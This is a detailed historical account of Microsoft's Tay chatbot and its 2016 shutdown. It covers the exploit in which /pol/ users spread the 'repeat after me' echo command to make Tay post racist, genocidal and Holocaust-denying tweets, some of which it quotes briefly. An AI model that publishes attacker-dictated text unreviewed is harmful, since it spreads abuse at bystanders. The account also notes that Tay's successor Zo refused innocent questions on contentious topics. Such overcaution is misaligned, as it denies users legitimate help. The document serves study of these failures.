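# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and its shutdown in March 2016

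## What Tay was and how it was meant to work

Tay was a chatbot, a program that converses with people in text. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later, after users got it to post racist and inflammatory messages. People still argue about whether those users or the company deserve the blame, and whether the quick shutdown is evidence that people can simply switch off an AI system that misbehaves.

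### Chatbots before large language models

Chatbots in 2016 worked very differently from today's, which run on large language models. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and they compose nearly every answer afresh. Developers in 2016 relied on older methods and often combined them.

The oldest method uses written rules. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) traces it back to Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. Eliza searched each message for a pattern and filled in a reply template prepared for it. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program swapped the pronouns and returned her sentence as a question. Richard Wallace's Alice, from 1995, added a markup language, AIML, that let other people write patterns and replies for their own chatbots. Rules give their author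 close control but work only for remarks the author foresaw. Assistants such as Apple's Siri still worked somewhat like this in 2016. They picked out keywords for fairly narrow tasks and gave programmed replies, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016).

Stored replies cover a far wider range of messages. The builder gathers a very large number of exchanges between people, from social networks for example, and files each reply under the message that prompted it. When a user writes something, the program searches the collection for similar messages and sends back a reply that somebody once gave to one of them. Shum and colleagues liken the process to web search. The replies read like human writing because people wrote them, but they can also be rude or false unless the builder has cleaned the collection first.

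A neural network can also write a new reply. It converts the incoming message into a list of numbers, then produces one word after another until it reaches an end marker. The results in those years were erratic. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, recalled a network that Google had trained on film and television subtitles. It produced the reply "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth" to a question about the purpose of existence. Merity complained that journalists made much of such lines, although the network was essentially generating random film quotes.

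Builders could combine all of this in one system, with rules for commands and delicate subjects, stored replies for common small talk, a neural network for everything else, and a ranking program to choose among the candidates. Microsoft tested the combination on XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that three human judges rated replies on a scale from 0 to 2. Stored replies alone averaged 0.87, the neural network alone 0.40, and the two together 1.09. Two thirds of the network's own replies got a zero. At that stage of the technology, a chatbot that seemed pleasant to talk to relied heavily on sentences that people had already written.

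### Tay as Microsoft presented it

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and the team behind its search engine, Bing, built Tay. On Tay's website they described it as an experiment in "conversational understanding" and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, the main users of mobile chat services in the country, as Snopes noted in *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, the apology he published on 25 March, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, called Tay a chatbot for entertainment. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, thought such programs could also study a group of consumers more cheaply than human researchers could.

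MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) says Microsoft gave Tay the personality of a flippant 19-year-old. The website advertised an "A.I. fam from the internet that's got zero chill", slang for a friend without restraint. At least one commenter on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, found the line embarrassing. A reviewer for The Next Web (2016) thought Microsoft had mostly got the tone right, with loose grammar, plenty of emoji and pauses between bursts of text, though Tay was easy to confuse.

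People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and Microsoft's own GroupMe. It also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Strangers could read Tay's replies on Twitter, unlike on the messaging apps, and this soon mattered a great deal. Some of Tay's functions were fixed commands, such as telling a joke or a story, giving a horoscope, or rating a photo the user sent. Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens* also lists the party game "would you rather".

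Microsoft explained the source of Tay's words in about two sentences. The main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the website text in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote further material. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, thought the comedians' influence was noticeable. When a user asked who had created it, Tay named a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab and added that they were "what u would call my parents". The OnMSFT reporter noticed on launch day that Tay sometimes repeated replies on Twitter, as one would expect if some of them were prewritten.

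The best-known sentence of the launch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", was an ambiguous promise. On the website it went on to mention a more personal experience for the user, and Tay recorded each user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Microsoft could keep anonymised conversations for up to a year, though users could have their profiles deleted. "Smarter" could therefore mean that Tay learned about the person it was talking to. One of its developers told BuzzFeed much the same on launch day, saying Tay would improve "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Reason by Walker, 2016).

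The promise can also mean that each conversation would change how Tay talked to everybody. Lee's apology gives this reading some support, because he wrote that the team had expected wider use to make the AI "get better and better". But he did not say whether Tay would improve by learning directly from conversations or through new versions that engineers released after reading the logs. People still dispute whether Tay learned anything from its users during its hours in public.

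### XiaoIce, the Chinese predecessor

Microsoft had some reason for confidence. In May 2014 it had released XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China on services that included the messaging app WeChat and the social network Weibo. Microsoft said about 40 million people were using XiaoIce when Tay appeared, though smaller numbers also circulated. Two weeks before Tay's launch, *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (Vanian, 2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo and was chatting with 15 million of them. This may explain the smaller numbers, since Microsoft's figure may include many people who followed the account but rarely or never wrote to it.

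Yongdong Wang, who led the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, wrote in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) that its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with roughly two for an ordinary digital assistant. Lee explained that this success had led the company to wonder whether a similar chatbot would charm people in a very different culture, and Tay was its first attempt to find out. But XiaoIce had succeeded in a country with tighter limits on speech, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out, so its good record was weak evidence about what would happen on Twitter.

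Microsoft has published far more about how XiaoIce works than about how Tay did, although the fullest account, by Zhou and colleagues, describes a version from two years after Tay. In that version, the program first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then collects candidate replies. Up to 400 come from stored exchanges and up to 20 from a neural network, and a search through sentences from public lectures and news articles can add 400 more. A ranking program scores each candidate for relevance and for fit with XiaoIce's personality, and the system picks at random among those that score above a threshold. If no candidate qualifies, or if the user's message contains something improper, XiaoIce falls back on a line from its human editors, such as "Let us talk about something else."

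XiaoIce also drew on its own conversations. Wang wrote in January 2016 that 26 percent of the data in its core chat software came from its exchanges with users, and he spoke of a "self-learning" loop. By 2018, Zhou and colleagues report, XiaoIce was taking 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations. Such a system can pick up its users' language without any retraining of a neural network, because part of a stored exchange with one person may be used weeks later as a reply to someone else. This makes filtering very important. Microsoft's engineers removed exchanges containing personal information or inappropriate content before adding the rest to XiaoIce's collection.

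Microsoft did not say in its launch material or in Lee's apology how much of XiaoIce's software went into Tay. *Meet Tay, the creepy-realistic robot who talks just like a teen*, a launch-day article that ran in the Daily Herald, openly drew on what was known about XiaoIce to describe Tay, because Microsoft had revealed so little about the new chatbot. This is reasonable, since XiaoIce inspired Tay, but it remains an inference.

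### Safeguards, and what Microsoft never published

Lee wrote that before releasing Tay, his colleagues had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions. They had also filtered the public data before Tay drew on it. Tay gave prepared answers on some sensitive subjects. One of these, according to New America, was the 2014 death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold.

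Builders usually stop a chatbot from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", but Tay apparently had no such block, according to WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Merity also asked why the team had not at least removed everything about Hitler from the training data. These criticisms don't contradict Lee, because a team can filter its source text and write careful answers for a handful of topics without checking outgoing messages for particular words. Microsoft never published a list of what its filters blocked, so nobody outside the company can say where the filtering fell short.

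Microsoft disclosed little about Tay's design. It did not say which AI techniques Tay used, and it identified the training material only as "public data", without naming the sites or the period it came from. New America was still criticising that vagueness three years later. Microsoft also did not explain whether a user's message, once Tay had answered it, went into a common store, that user's profile or only a log.

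Specialists could only guess how Tay worked, and their guesses differ. Smerity thought it was most likely built around a neural network like Google's, and considered it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after its release. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, concluded that Tay ran on the old Alice rules or a similar library, according to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*. Both could be partly right, since builders freely mixed methods. But neither had seen Tay's code, and everything outsiders have since written about how it worked is based on its visible replies and a few paragraphs from Microsoft.

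### Hosted services, online learning and the switch-off objection

Tay was a hosted service, software that ran on Microsoft's own computers. When someone wrote to it on Twitter or Kik, their message went to Microsoft's system, which sent back a reply. Because nobody else had a copy of the program, Microsoft could shut Tay down for everyone at once.

In online learning, the messages a system receives while in public use change its later behaviour. A chatbot's makers can inspect its initial training text before release, but with online learning some of the material comes from strangers and can affect what the chatbot says to other users before any employee has looked at it.

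The switch-off objection is the argument that AI poses no great danger because people can turn off a system that misbehaves. Tay is a natural example for people who make this argument, since Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day of launch. Critics reply that Tay was an easy case because it ran on Microsoft's machines and had no reason to resist.

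## From launch to takedown, 23 and 24 March 2016

Tay posted its first tweet, a greeting to the world, at 8:14 am Eastern time on Wednesday 23 March and its last at 12:20 am the next day, so its first release lasted 16 hours and 6 minutes. The tweet times are reliable to the second because every tweet's ID number contains a timestamp, as Twitter's *So what is Snowflake?* explains. Dividing the ID number by 2 to the power of 22 gives the milliseconds since a starting moment in November 2010. Epoch Converter's *Snowflake ID timestamps on Discord, X/Twitter, Instagram, Mastodon and others* lists that starting moment.

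Early coverage was friendly. At 2:46 pm on launch day, Vanian described Tay as a sarcastic millennial who couldn't stop cracking jokes on Twitter. The article didn't mention abuse, although hostile users had already found Tay.

### The thread on /pol/

4chan is a message board where anyone can post text and pictures without an account or a real name. Its politics board, /pol/ ("politically incorrect"), is notorious for racist and antisemitic posts, and many of its regulars enjoy provoking people they consider respectable. The board is also very busy. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, reported that a YouTuber had trained a chatbot on three and a half years of /pol/ posts, 134.5 million in total, or about 105,000 a day.

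Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, puts the first /pol/ post about Tay at around 2 pm Eastern. Russell Thomas, the doctoral student who thought Tay ran on the old Alice rules, searched the board's threads within days of the takedown and dated the first one to 11:00 am, without naming a time zone. He was almost certainly reading Pacific time, since he marked updates to his own article as Pacific and 11:00 am Pacific is 2 pm Eastern. Thomas also dated the discovery of the echo command to about 16:50 and the first instructions for using it to 16:55, which would be about 7:50 pm and 7:55 pm Eastern if those times are Pacific too.

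Know Your Meme counted 315 replies in the thread and more than 15 screenshots. Users wrote to Tay on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe and posted screenshots of answers that amused them. Many of their messages were about the board's favourite subjects, such as Hitler and Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry that began in 2014. Thomas found no sign that anyone in these threads understood how Tay worked. He thought they spent nearly six hours trying things more or less at random, which got plenty of laughs but did not corrupt the chatbot.

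Then a Twitter user stumbled on the echo command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user sent next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove that they worked. From then on, it took no skill to make Tay post something vile. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user used the echo command instead.

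When the instructions appeared, it was just before 5 p.m. at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. The company left Tay running for almost four and a half more hours, long enough for roughly 26,000 more tweets at its average rate.

According to BuzzFeed News, people outside 4chan also noticed that Tay would say almost anything and joined in the abuse, including the user who had failed with the antisemitic remark. Word also spread on 8chan, a similar message board with looser rules. BuzzFeed News wrote of "factions" from both boards, and Fortune (2016) traced many of the pranksters to them. But BuzzFeed News did not identify or date a specific 8chan thread, so 8chan's part is much harder to judge than that of /pol/.

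### What Tay posted

The worst tweets called for genocide. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) mentions one with slurs for both Black people and Jews. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) suggests that a call for genocide it reproduces came from the echo command. In other cases Tay agreed with what a user had just written. When someone blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tay replied "Okay" and restated the claim, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016).

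Tay also praised Hitler and, when asked whether the Holocaust had happened, answered that "it was made up". In one of its most widely shared tweets, it blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks, referred to Barack Obama with a racist insult and rated Hitler above him. The tweet also called Donald Trump, then running for president, the only hope left.

Some of Tay's abuse targeted particular women. At 9:31 pm the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot of Tay answering another user with a sexual insult about Quinn. "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me," Quinn wrote. Tay's tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, contradicted each other. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found one that called her a hero and a beautiful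 woman and another that denied she was a woman. No user had told Tay to repeat either line. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism, and The Verge reasonably concluded that the chatbot had no coherent ideology.

Users also misused Tay's photo game. When somebody sent in a picture, the program circled a face and added a caption. This could be harmless with a photograph of Trump, but users soon sent in Hitler. Tay labelled him "SWAG ALERT" and described him as having had swagger since before the internet existed. Smerity pointed out that the game was easy to exploit because it had only a few captions. Almost any cheerful caption would become praise for a mass murderer if a user sent in his photograph, so Tay did not need to have learned anything about Hitler.

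Tay could also produce offensive tweets without a hostile user. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". This tweet probably went out before 8 pm Eastern on 23 March. News sites that embedded it show the date 23 March, while Quinn's complaint from 9:31 pm that evening appears under 24 March. The dates therefore seem to follow universal time, in which 24 March began at 8 pm Eastern. If so, Tay posted the line before the instructions appeared on /pol/ or at most a few minutes after, and the rush to use the echo command is unlikely to explain it.

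Nobody outside Microsoft can say what share of Tay's tweets was abusive. When someone asked for a full transcript on Wikipedia's *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), a contributor replied on 25 March that probably none existed, because Microsoft had deleted so much and nobody was known to archive deleted tweets systematically. The surviving tweets are largely those that people screenshotted because they were the most shocking or funniest. They are good evidence of what Tay could be made to post, but a poor guide to what a typical user saw.

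### A hundred tweets a minute

The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets by Tay. Over 16 hours, that averages about 100 a minute, not including its private conversations on Kik and GroupMe. The rate may well have been higher during the evening, but Microsoft never published hourly figures.

If a reviewer needed ten seconds to read a reply and the message it answered, one person could check six replies a minute, and Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working without a break to approve every tweet before it went out. Covering the 16 hours in two shifts would have taken 34. That is a lot of staff for an entertainment chatbot, but Microsoft could have afforded them. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, quoted by Ingram (2016), thought the company could have moderated Tay by hand if it had accepted slower replies. But speed was part of Tay's appeal, and human reviewers could not have kept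 up if it had become as popular as XiaoIce.

Smerity concluded from the number of tweets that there could have been little or no quality control. At that volume, he argued, people were almost certain to find any insulting reply the system could produce. This seems right, because users could freely try one message after another and needed only one success to get a screenshot.

Microsoft could have had people check only the suspicious tweets. If software had held back one tweet in a hundred, a single reviewer would have had a minute to consider each. But it would have been hard for the software to pick the right tweets. A list of forbidden words would have caught many of the slurs Tay repeated, but not "it was made up", which contains no offensive word and is vile only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. To catch that reply, the software would have had to examine the user's message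 as well.

### Deletions and the farewell tweet

Microsoft began deleting tweets while Tay was still running. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash course in racism* (2016) links to a tweet from a user who thought the company should have left the offending tweets up as a reminder of how dangerous AI could become. The tweet's ID dates it to 10:50 pm on 23 March, an hour and a half before the takedown. The Verge reported that the clean-up started on the morning of 24 March, but this tweet shows that it started earlier, at least in Eastern time.

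Employees may also have intervened in Tay's replies. The Washington Post noticed that Tay had answered one user's message about Gamergate with "i think i do", apparently in support, but then sent several people almost identical replies condemning the campaign and declaring all genders equal. The newspaper took this as a sign that the team, which included editorial staff, was correcting Tay. That is plausible, but the condemnation could also have been a prepared answer that only some wordings triggered. The examples are dated 23 March, so they too probably went out before 8 pm, well before the earliest deletions with a firm time. Microsoft never said which explanation was correct.

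Some users resented the apparent editing and protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. The Next Web (2016) quoted one who accused Microsoft of "lobotomizing" the chatbot for being racist. According to Know Your Meme, users on /pol/ drew Tay as a girl in Nazi dress with the Microsoft logo on her ponytail, and these drawings became more popular after the changes. Part of the outcry therefore came from people who had preferred the abusive version.

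Tay signed off at 12:20 am with the tweet "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Hernandez (2016) reported in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* that a banner on its website read "Going offline for a while to absorb it all". Reuters sent the account a private message later that day and received a reply that Tay was away and would be back soon. Microsoft kept up the teenage persona to the end, and neither the tweet nor the banner mentioned the abuse.

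The deletions continued after the takedown. The Gervais tweet disappeared on Thursday morning while a Washington Post reporter was writing about it. Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016) reported that most of the account's messages were gone by the afternoon and that the farewell was the latest one left. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) noted that many of the offensive tweets were still circulating as screenshots.

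### How coordinated the attack was

Microsoft's first press statement came out on the morning of 24 March, and The Verge added it to its article at 10:52 am. The company called Tay a machine learning project and acknowledged that some of its responses were inappropriate, saying they reflected "the types of interactions some people are having with it". It promised "some adjustments" and did not mention an attack.

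In a firmer statement later that day, the company told several news organisations that within 24 hours of launch it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Reuters noted that the spokesperson did not elaborate. The company called the effort a "coordinated attack" in its apology of 25 March. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) still described it as coordinated.

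The /pol/ thread is the best evidence for this description. People there chose the same target and showed each other what worked, and somebody published instructions for the echo command within minutes of its discovery. A year later, on Wikipedia's discussion page, a contributor who claimed to have taken part recalled a growing number of 4chan users who had agreed to wreck the chatbot. Nobody can verify this account, but it fits what Thomas found.

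Other details suggest much less coordination. Users spent almost six hours trying things at random, which would be odd if they had a plan. Thomas credits the key discovery to a Twitter user who came across it by accident. People who had simply noticed the spectacle then joined in, and the Gervais reply seems to have come about without malice from anyone. Another contributor to the Wikipedia discussion doubted that 4chan had sent enough people to make much difference. The thread's 315 replies, compared with 96,000 tweets, are only weak evidence for that view, since one person could send Tay hundreds of messages and many people read /pol/ without posting.

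It is fair to call the attack "coordinated" only in the sense that a crowd shared a target and, from 7:55 pm, a method. There is no public evidence that anyone planned it in advance or directed the participants. Microsoft's records should have shown how many accounts used the echo command and how many of them first wrote to Tay after the instructions appeared, but the company published neither number.

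## Whether the attackers or Microsoft were to blame

The dispute is about how far the malice of the people who got Tay to praise Hitler excuses Microsoft. Nobody involved defends those people. Microsoft blamed an attack but accepted responsibility for failing to foresee it. Critics replied that the attack was easy to foresee. Some academics think that several parties share the responsibility, or that the usual ways of assigning it don't work in this case.

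### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft went further in its apology of 25 March than in its two press statements of the day before. Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for Tay's offensive tweets, and that they did not represent its values or how it had designed the chatbot. He did not name Zoë Quinn, anyone else Tay had insulted, or the groups whose murder it had called for.

Lee then defended the team's preparation, saying the specific purpose of its stress tests was to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". That is an odd purpose for a stress test, and it suggests that the testers mostly checked whether well-meaning people enjoyed the conversation and paid less attention to what a hostile crowd could get Tay to say. Lee also wrote that the team had prepared for "many types of abuses", but he didn't say which ones it had tried, or whether Microsoft had asked anyone to spend a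 few days trying to break the chatbot.

He next claimed that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. The attack was real, though loosely coordinated, and it supports a serious argument in Microsoft's favour, that the users chose the words. With the echo command, a user dictated the whole tweet and Tay's account posted it. Alex Champandard, who worked in AI, argued on Twitter that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make, and that blaming bot developers for such exchanges would halt progress in creative AI.

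The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) disagreed in *Bot authoring is not tool building*. She argued that people use Photoshop to make their own works, but Tay was a finished work with a single author. If Microsoft had released a kit for making chatbots and 4 percent of people had made abusive ones, Bryson wrote, we might condemn those people while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. Tay was instead one chatbot that Microsoft encouraged many people to talk to, so she considered it strictly Microsoft's responsibility. Her argument is convincing for tweets that no user dictated, such as the one about Ricky Gervais, but less convincing for the echo command, which let users treat Tay as a tool. Even so, Microsoft had decided to let Tay publish strangers' words before anyone at the company had read them.

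Lee admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not explain it, as Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) and the BBC's *Tay* both pointed out. The echo command is the obvious candidate. If Lee meant that, the team missed a very simple problem that a tester would have found within a minute by asking Tay to repeat a slur. A subtler weakness in how Tay handled users' messages would be easier to forgive.

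Readers have interpreted Lee's acceptance of responsibility differently. Bryson thought Microsoft should have known better, but was happy to support the company because it had taken responsibility for its mistake. Bryson contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had insisted at a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for them did not understand agency. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, thought Lee had blamed the users. Lee's wording allows both readings. He took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which covers only a failure of foresight. He did not take responsibility for letting Tay post without review, or for leaving it online for more than four hours after the instructions for the echo command appeared.

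Lee also said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". This standard was vague, because almost any preparation would have been better than the first attempt, and Lee did not mention a test or an outside reviewer. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally relaunched Tay without applying the standard.

He ended by arguing that developers need to test AI systems on many people, often in public, because they cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. These systems draw on both good and bad interactions with people, he wrote, so the challenges are as much social as technical. Azeem Azhar criticised the launch but partly agreed. He said in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* that AI systems will have to learn somewhere similar to the real world. But he also asked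 what would have happened if Tay had been bidding on the stock market or deciding which hospital patients to treat first.

Microsoft didn't have to begin with everyone on Twitter, even though Lee was right that a crowd will find weaknesses that a small team misses. The company could have started with a limited number of users on Kik and GroupMe, where Tay's replies were private. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student essay from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, suggests that Tay could have learned only from private messages, which would have denied trolls their audience. Some trolls would still have posted screenshots, as users of /pol/ did with their private chats, but a screenshot on a message board does less damage than a tweet from Microsoft's own account.

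### Nadella's remarks and what Microsoft changed

On 30 March, the day of the accidental relaunch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke at the company's annual developer conference, where Microsoft was announcing tools for building bots into apps such as Skype and Slack. According to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*, he said bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful, and conceded that Tay had fallen short. He added that Microsoft wanted to build technology that "gets the best of humanity, not the worst", which leaves unclear whether he blamed people or the technology.

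At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella made a clearer and broader commitment than Lee's. Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that Nadella said Tay had influenced Microsoft's design principles and that "we have to take accountability". He said the company needed above all to foresee such attacks, but was also accountable for making its AI behave properly in general.

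In February 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, quotes him as saying that the lesson was to get serious about safety, not to avoid such projects. Scott said the company had since written principles and applied them, which made colleagues less resistant to launching products with OpenAI's technology. He had an interest in telling the story this way, because the interview came out the same week as a new version of Bing built on that technology.

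Journalists have credited Tay with more influence than Microsoft's executives have. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* links the chatbot to an article on AI safeguards that Nadella wrote for Slate about three months later. It then links that article to the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board that Microsoft set up in 2017, and to the Office of Responsible AI, which enforces policies, whereas Aether could only advise. ITPro dates the office to 2018, but *Aether Committee Microsoft*, a history of the committee, gives 2019. According to that history, the committee's reviews of sensitive uses led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others.

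These are substantial changes, but it is hard to tell how much Tay had to do with them. Natasha Crampton, the head of the office, does not mention the chatbot in the remarks ITPro quotes. Most of the policies were still being piloted in early 2020, four years after Tay's launch, which is slow if Tay was the main reason for them.

Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* calls the attack on Tay an early example of data poisoning, in which attackers feed a learning system chosen inputs to make its later behaviour worse. In 2020 Microsoft and twelve other organisations published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* opens its report on the catalogue with Tay, and says the attack had shown Microsoft that AI would bring threats of its own. Microsoft (2019) had already announced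 a paper on protecting AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction". The announcement did not name Tay, though few other incidents would have led a software company to list trolling as a security problem.

Microsoft tells other developers, "You are responsible for your bot's actions", in *Summary and resources*, the last page of a training module. By that rule, Microsoft was responsible for everything Tay posted, not just for failing to anticipate the attack.

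The most visible change was Tay's successor, Zo, which Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo cut off conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects, and if a user persisted, it left with a line like "im better than u bye". This made another Holocaust tweet much less likely, but Zo also refused innocent questions about those subjects.

### The case that Microsoft should have seen it coming

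Microsoft's current training course *Prepare for responsible AI* discusses Tay under the heading "Novel threats". Critics dispute that the threat was novel. On the day of the takedown, Ingram (2016) recalled in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Coca-Cola had launched a bot in 2015 that retweeted messages from fans, and that Gawker Media had got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Tay's echo command let strangers play the same prank.

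Azhar thought that any product manager would expect users to test a product's limits. He reminded Business Insider that pranksters had been hijacking online votes for nearly two decades, most recently a poll to name a British research ship, in which many people voted for Boaty McBoatface. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study of how people treat chatbots, in which De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry found that users tended to dominate the program, be rude to it and assume that it was stupid. Microsoft's research division probably knew of this work.

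After Tay insulted Zoë Quinn, Quinn tweeted that designers who were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Quinn also blamed "content-neutral algorithms", which treat all messages alike whatever they contain. These comments point to a gap in the preparation Lee described. User studies and tests of whether people enjoy a conversation show how a chatbot treats its users, but Quinn was not using Tay, which made the insult in a reply to someone else. Even if many testers had enjoyed talking to Tay, Microsoft would have learned little about the danger to people outside the conversation.

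Caroline Sinders, a researcher who worked on chatbots, made a similar criticism the day after the launch in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016). Sinders argued that if people can teach a chatbot to be racist, it has a design flaw and the designer is to blame. Sinders considered it a large oversight to release Tay on Twitter, which had a long history of harassment, especially of women.

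Besides moderation by hand, Azhar suggested blocking a list of terms and narrowing the range of replies, according to Ingram. Narrowing the range would have prevented more offensive replies than blocking terms, which would have missed Tay's denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft's team had already prepared answers about the death of Eric Garner and could have done the same for Hitler and Gamergate.

Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), make the fullest version of this criticism in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They focus on what they call learning software, which is any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software stays fixed after release, and some of its developers understand it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing, often inside a neural network that is hard to interpret.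 The paper argues that its developers therefore cannot be confident about how it will behave, and owe the public more care than the makers of other programs.

Miller and colleagues had written much of this before Tay existed. In 2008 they argued that designers and anyone who deploys a bot on the internet share a duty to avoid harm, and that ignorance of its future behaviour is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". These dates matter because almost any accident looks obvious in hindsight. But the warnings were very general. Microsoft could have learned from them to expect surprises from a learning chatbot, but not that people would make one praise Hitler within a day.

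The ethicists consider this enough. They reply to Lee that his team may not have anticipated this particular attack, but should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen and reduced that risk before the release. Lee and his critics agree that nobody can predict everything such a system will do in public. Lee concluded that developers therefore have to learn from public trials, while Miller and colleagues concluded that they should test the system thoroughly in a controlled setting before letting the public use it. The latter conclusion is better for Tay, because nobody urgently needed an entertainment chatbot and a delay would have done little harm.

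They call on developers of future systems to control what a system first learns from, be open about what they do not know, and allow for more testing, more filtering and longer lead times. They also want better laws and something like the boards that review university experiments on people. They believe such a board would probably have objected to Tay's unpredictable replies. They compare Tay with a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, in which the Tesla driver had agreed to try a new technology but the truck driver had not. Quinn, like the truck driver, had not volunteered for Microsoft's experiment.

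Miller and colleagues also reject the defence that Microsoft acted quickly once things went wrong. They write that people should have monitored Tay throughout its first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the abuse. This is true only if the monitors had approved each tweet before it appeared. They also ask whether Microsoft reacted to the tweets themselves or only to the outcry over them. The early deletions partly answer this, because they show that somebody at Microsoft knew about some of the offensive tweets well before the takedown and left Tay running, for reasons unknown outside the company.

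### Whether XiaoIce was a fair test

Microsoft's best defense against the charge of negligence is that it had run XiaoIce in China for almost two years, with tens of millions of users and no comparable scandal. That experience gave it some reason to believe it knew how people would treat a chatbot.

Vanian explained why XiaoIce's record was misleading. XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored internet, so most of its material was inoffensive, at least to the Chinese authorities. Local watchdogs would probably also have stopped trolls who tried to corrupt it. XiaoIce's good behaviour may therefore have depended on controls that Microsoft had not built and could not use on Twitter. Neff and Nagy add that the Chinese networks were less public, so a prankster there had a smaller audience to impress.

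Neff and Nagy write that "the same code" behaved well in China and became "a racist sociopath" in the United States. If the code was the same, that would be strong evidence that the setting made the difference, but Microsoft never said how much of the software from XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, went into Tay. XiaoIce may have behaved better because it had better filters or no echo command.

XiaoIce was evidence that people enjoyed long conversations with a chatbot and that Microsoft could run one for millions of them, but it was a poor test of resistance to organised abuse. Lee practically conceded this in his apology when he described Tay as a trial in "a radically different cultural environment". He also mentioned Microsoft's experiences in Japan, which has no censorship comparable to China's and might have been a fairer test, but he gave no details.

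### Shared responsibility

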